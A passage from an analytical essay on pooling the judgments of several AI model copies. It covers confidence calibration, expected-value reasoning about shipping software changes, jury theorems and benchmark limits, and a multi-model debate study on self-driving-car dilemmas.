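At a minimum, the confidence would have to be *calibrated*, so that about 80% of the answers a copy gives with confidence 0.8 are right. We have too little evidence to assume this. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a study that compared unweighted votes with votes weighted by the models' confidence, before and after that confidence was calibrated. Weighting by calibrated confidence did slightly better than the other two methods. Kohli cites a finding that models acting as judges are poorly calibrated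 on questions where human annotators disagree.

Poor calibration can lead to bad decisions when the stakes are unequal. If Copy 1 is 90% confident that a change is sound, it calculates the expected value of shipping as 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. But if only 70% of the changes it rates this way are sound, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the company should hold the change back. The company should therefore compare past confidence with past results and correct the copies' stated confidence levels before using them as credences.

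Agreement among voters can serve as another measure of confidence. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the questions where they were unanimous and 63.1% of the others. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but their error rate of 9.1% was far above the 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent voters. As with stated confidence, the company should use past results to estimate how reliable a given level of agreement is.

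### What an answer key leaves out

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that jury theorems assume one option is objectively correct, and benchmarks with answer keys rely on the same assumption. Whether a change has a fault is a question with a correct answer, but whether to ship it also depends on the costs. Suppose that, given those costs, a company should ship a change only if the probability of a fault is below 0.25. The prior probability of a fault is 0.5, and five independent copies, each right 70% of the time, vote three to two that the change is sound. The probability of a fault is then 0.3, so the majority is probably right, but the company should still hold the change back.

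These benchmarks also don't test the Pareto condition, because they record one answer from each copy, not how it ranks the options or how strongly it prefers one. The unanimous errors Kohli reports show that a shared belief can be wrong. But the models had all read the same sentences, so pooling their evidence would not have corrected those errors. To learn when a group should overrule a unanimous preference, researchers would have to give the copies different evidence and unequal stakes.

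Testing Self-Sovereignty would take a different kind of problem, such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled the boxes according to the choice it expects. On an exam, choosing an answer gives the agent no new evidence about which answer is correct, so its future selves never disagree.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five different models 1,000 moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and compared the results with people's choices in an earlier study, rather than with an answer key. The models discussed each dilemma until they agreed or had completed five rounds. Discussion raised the rate of unanimity from 36.4% to 94.7%, but the average gap between the models' preferences and people's grew from 0.209 to 0.315.

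This experiment doesn't test the Pareto condition either, because the procedure automatically adopted any choice that was unanimous at the start. The models may also have had different values. The experiment compares one group decision per dilemma with all five first votes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of discussion. If each model independently chose to save humans over animals 80% of the time, 80% of the pooled votes would be for saving humans, but a majority vote would save them 94% of the time without any discussion.
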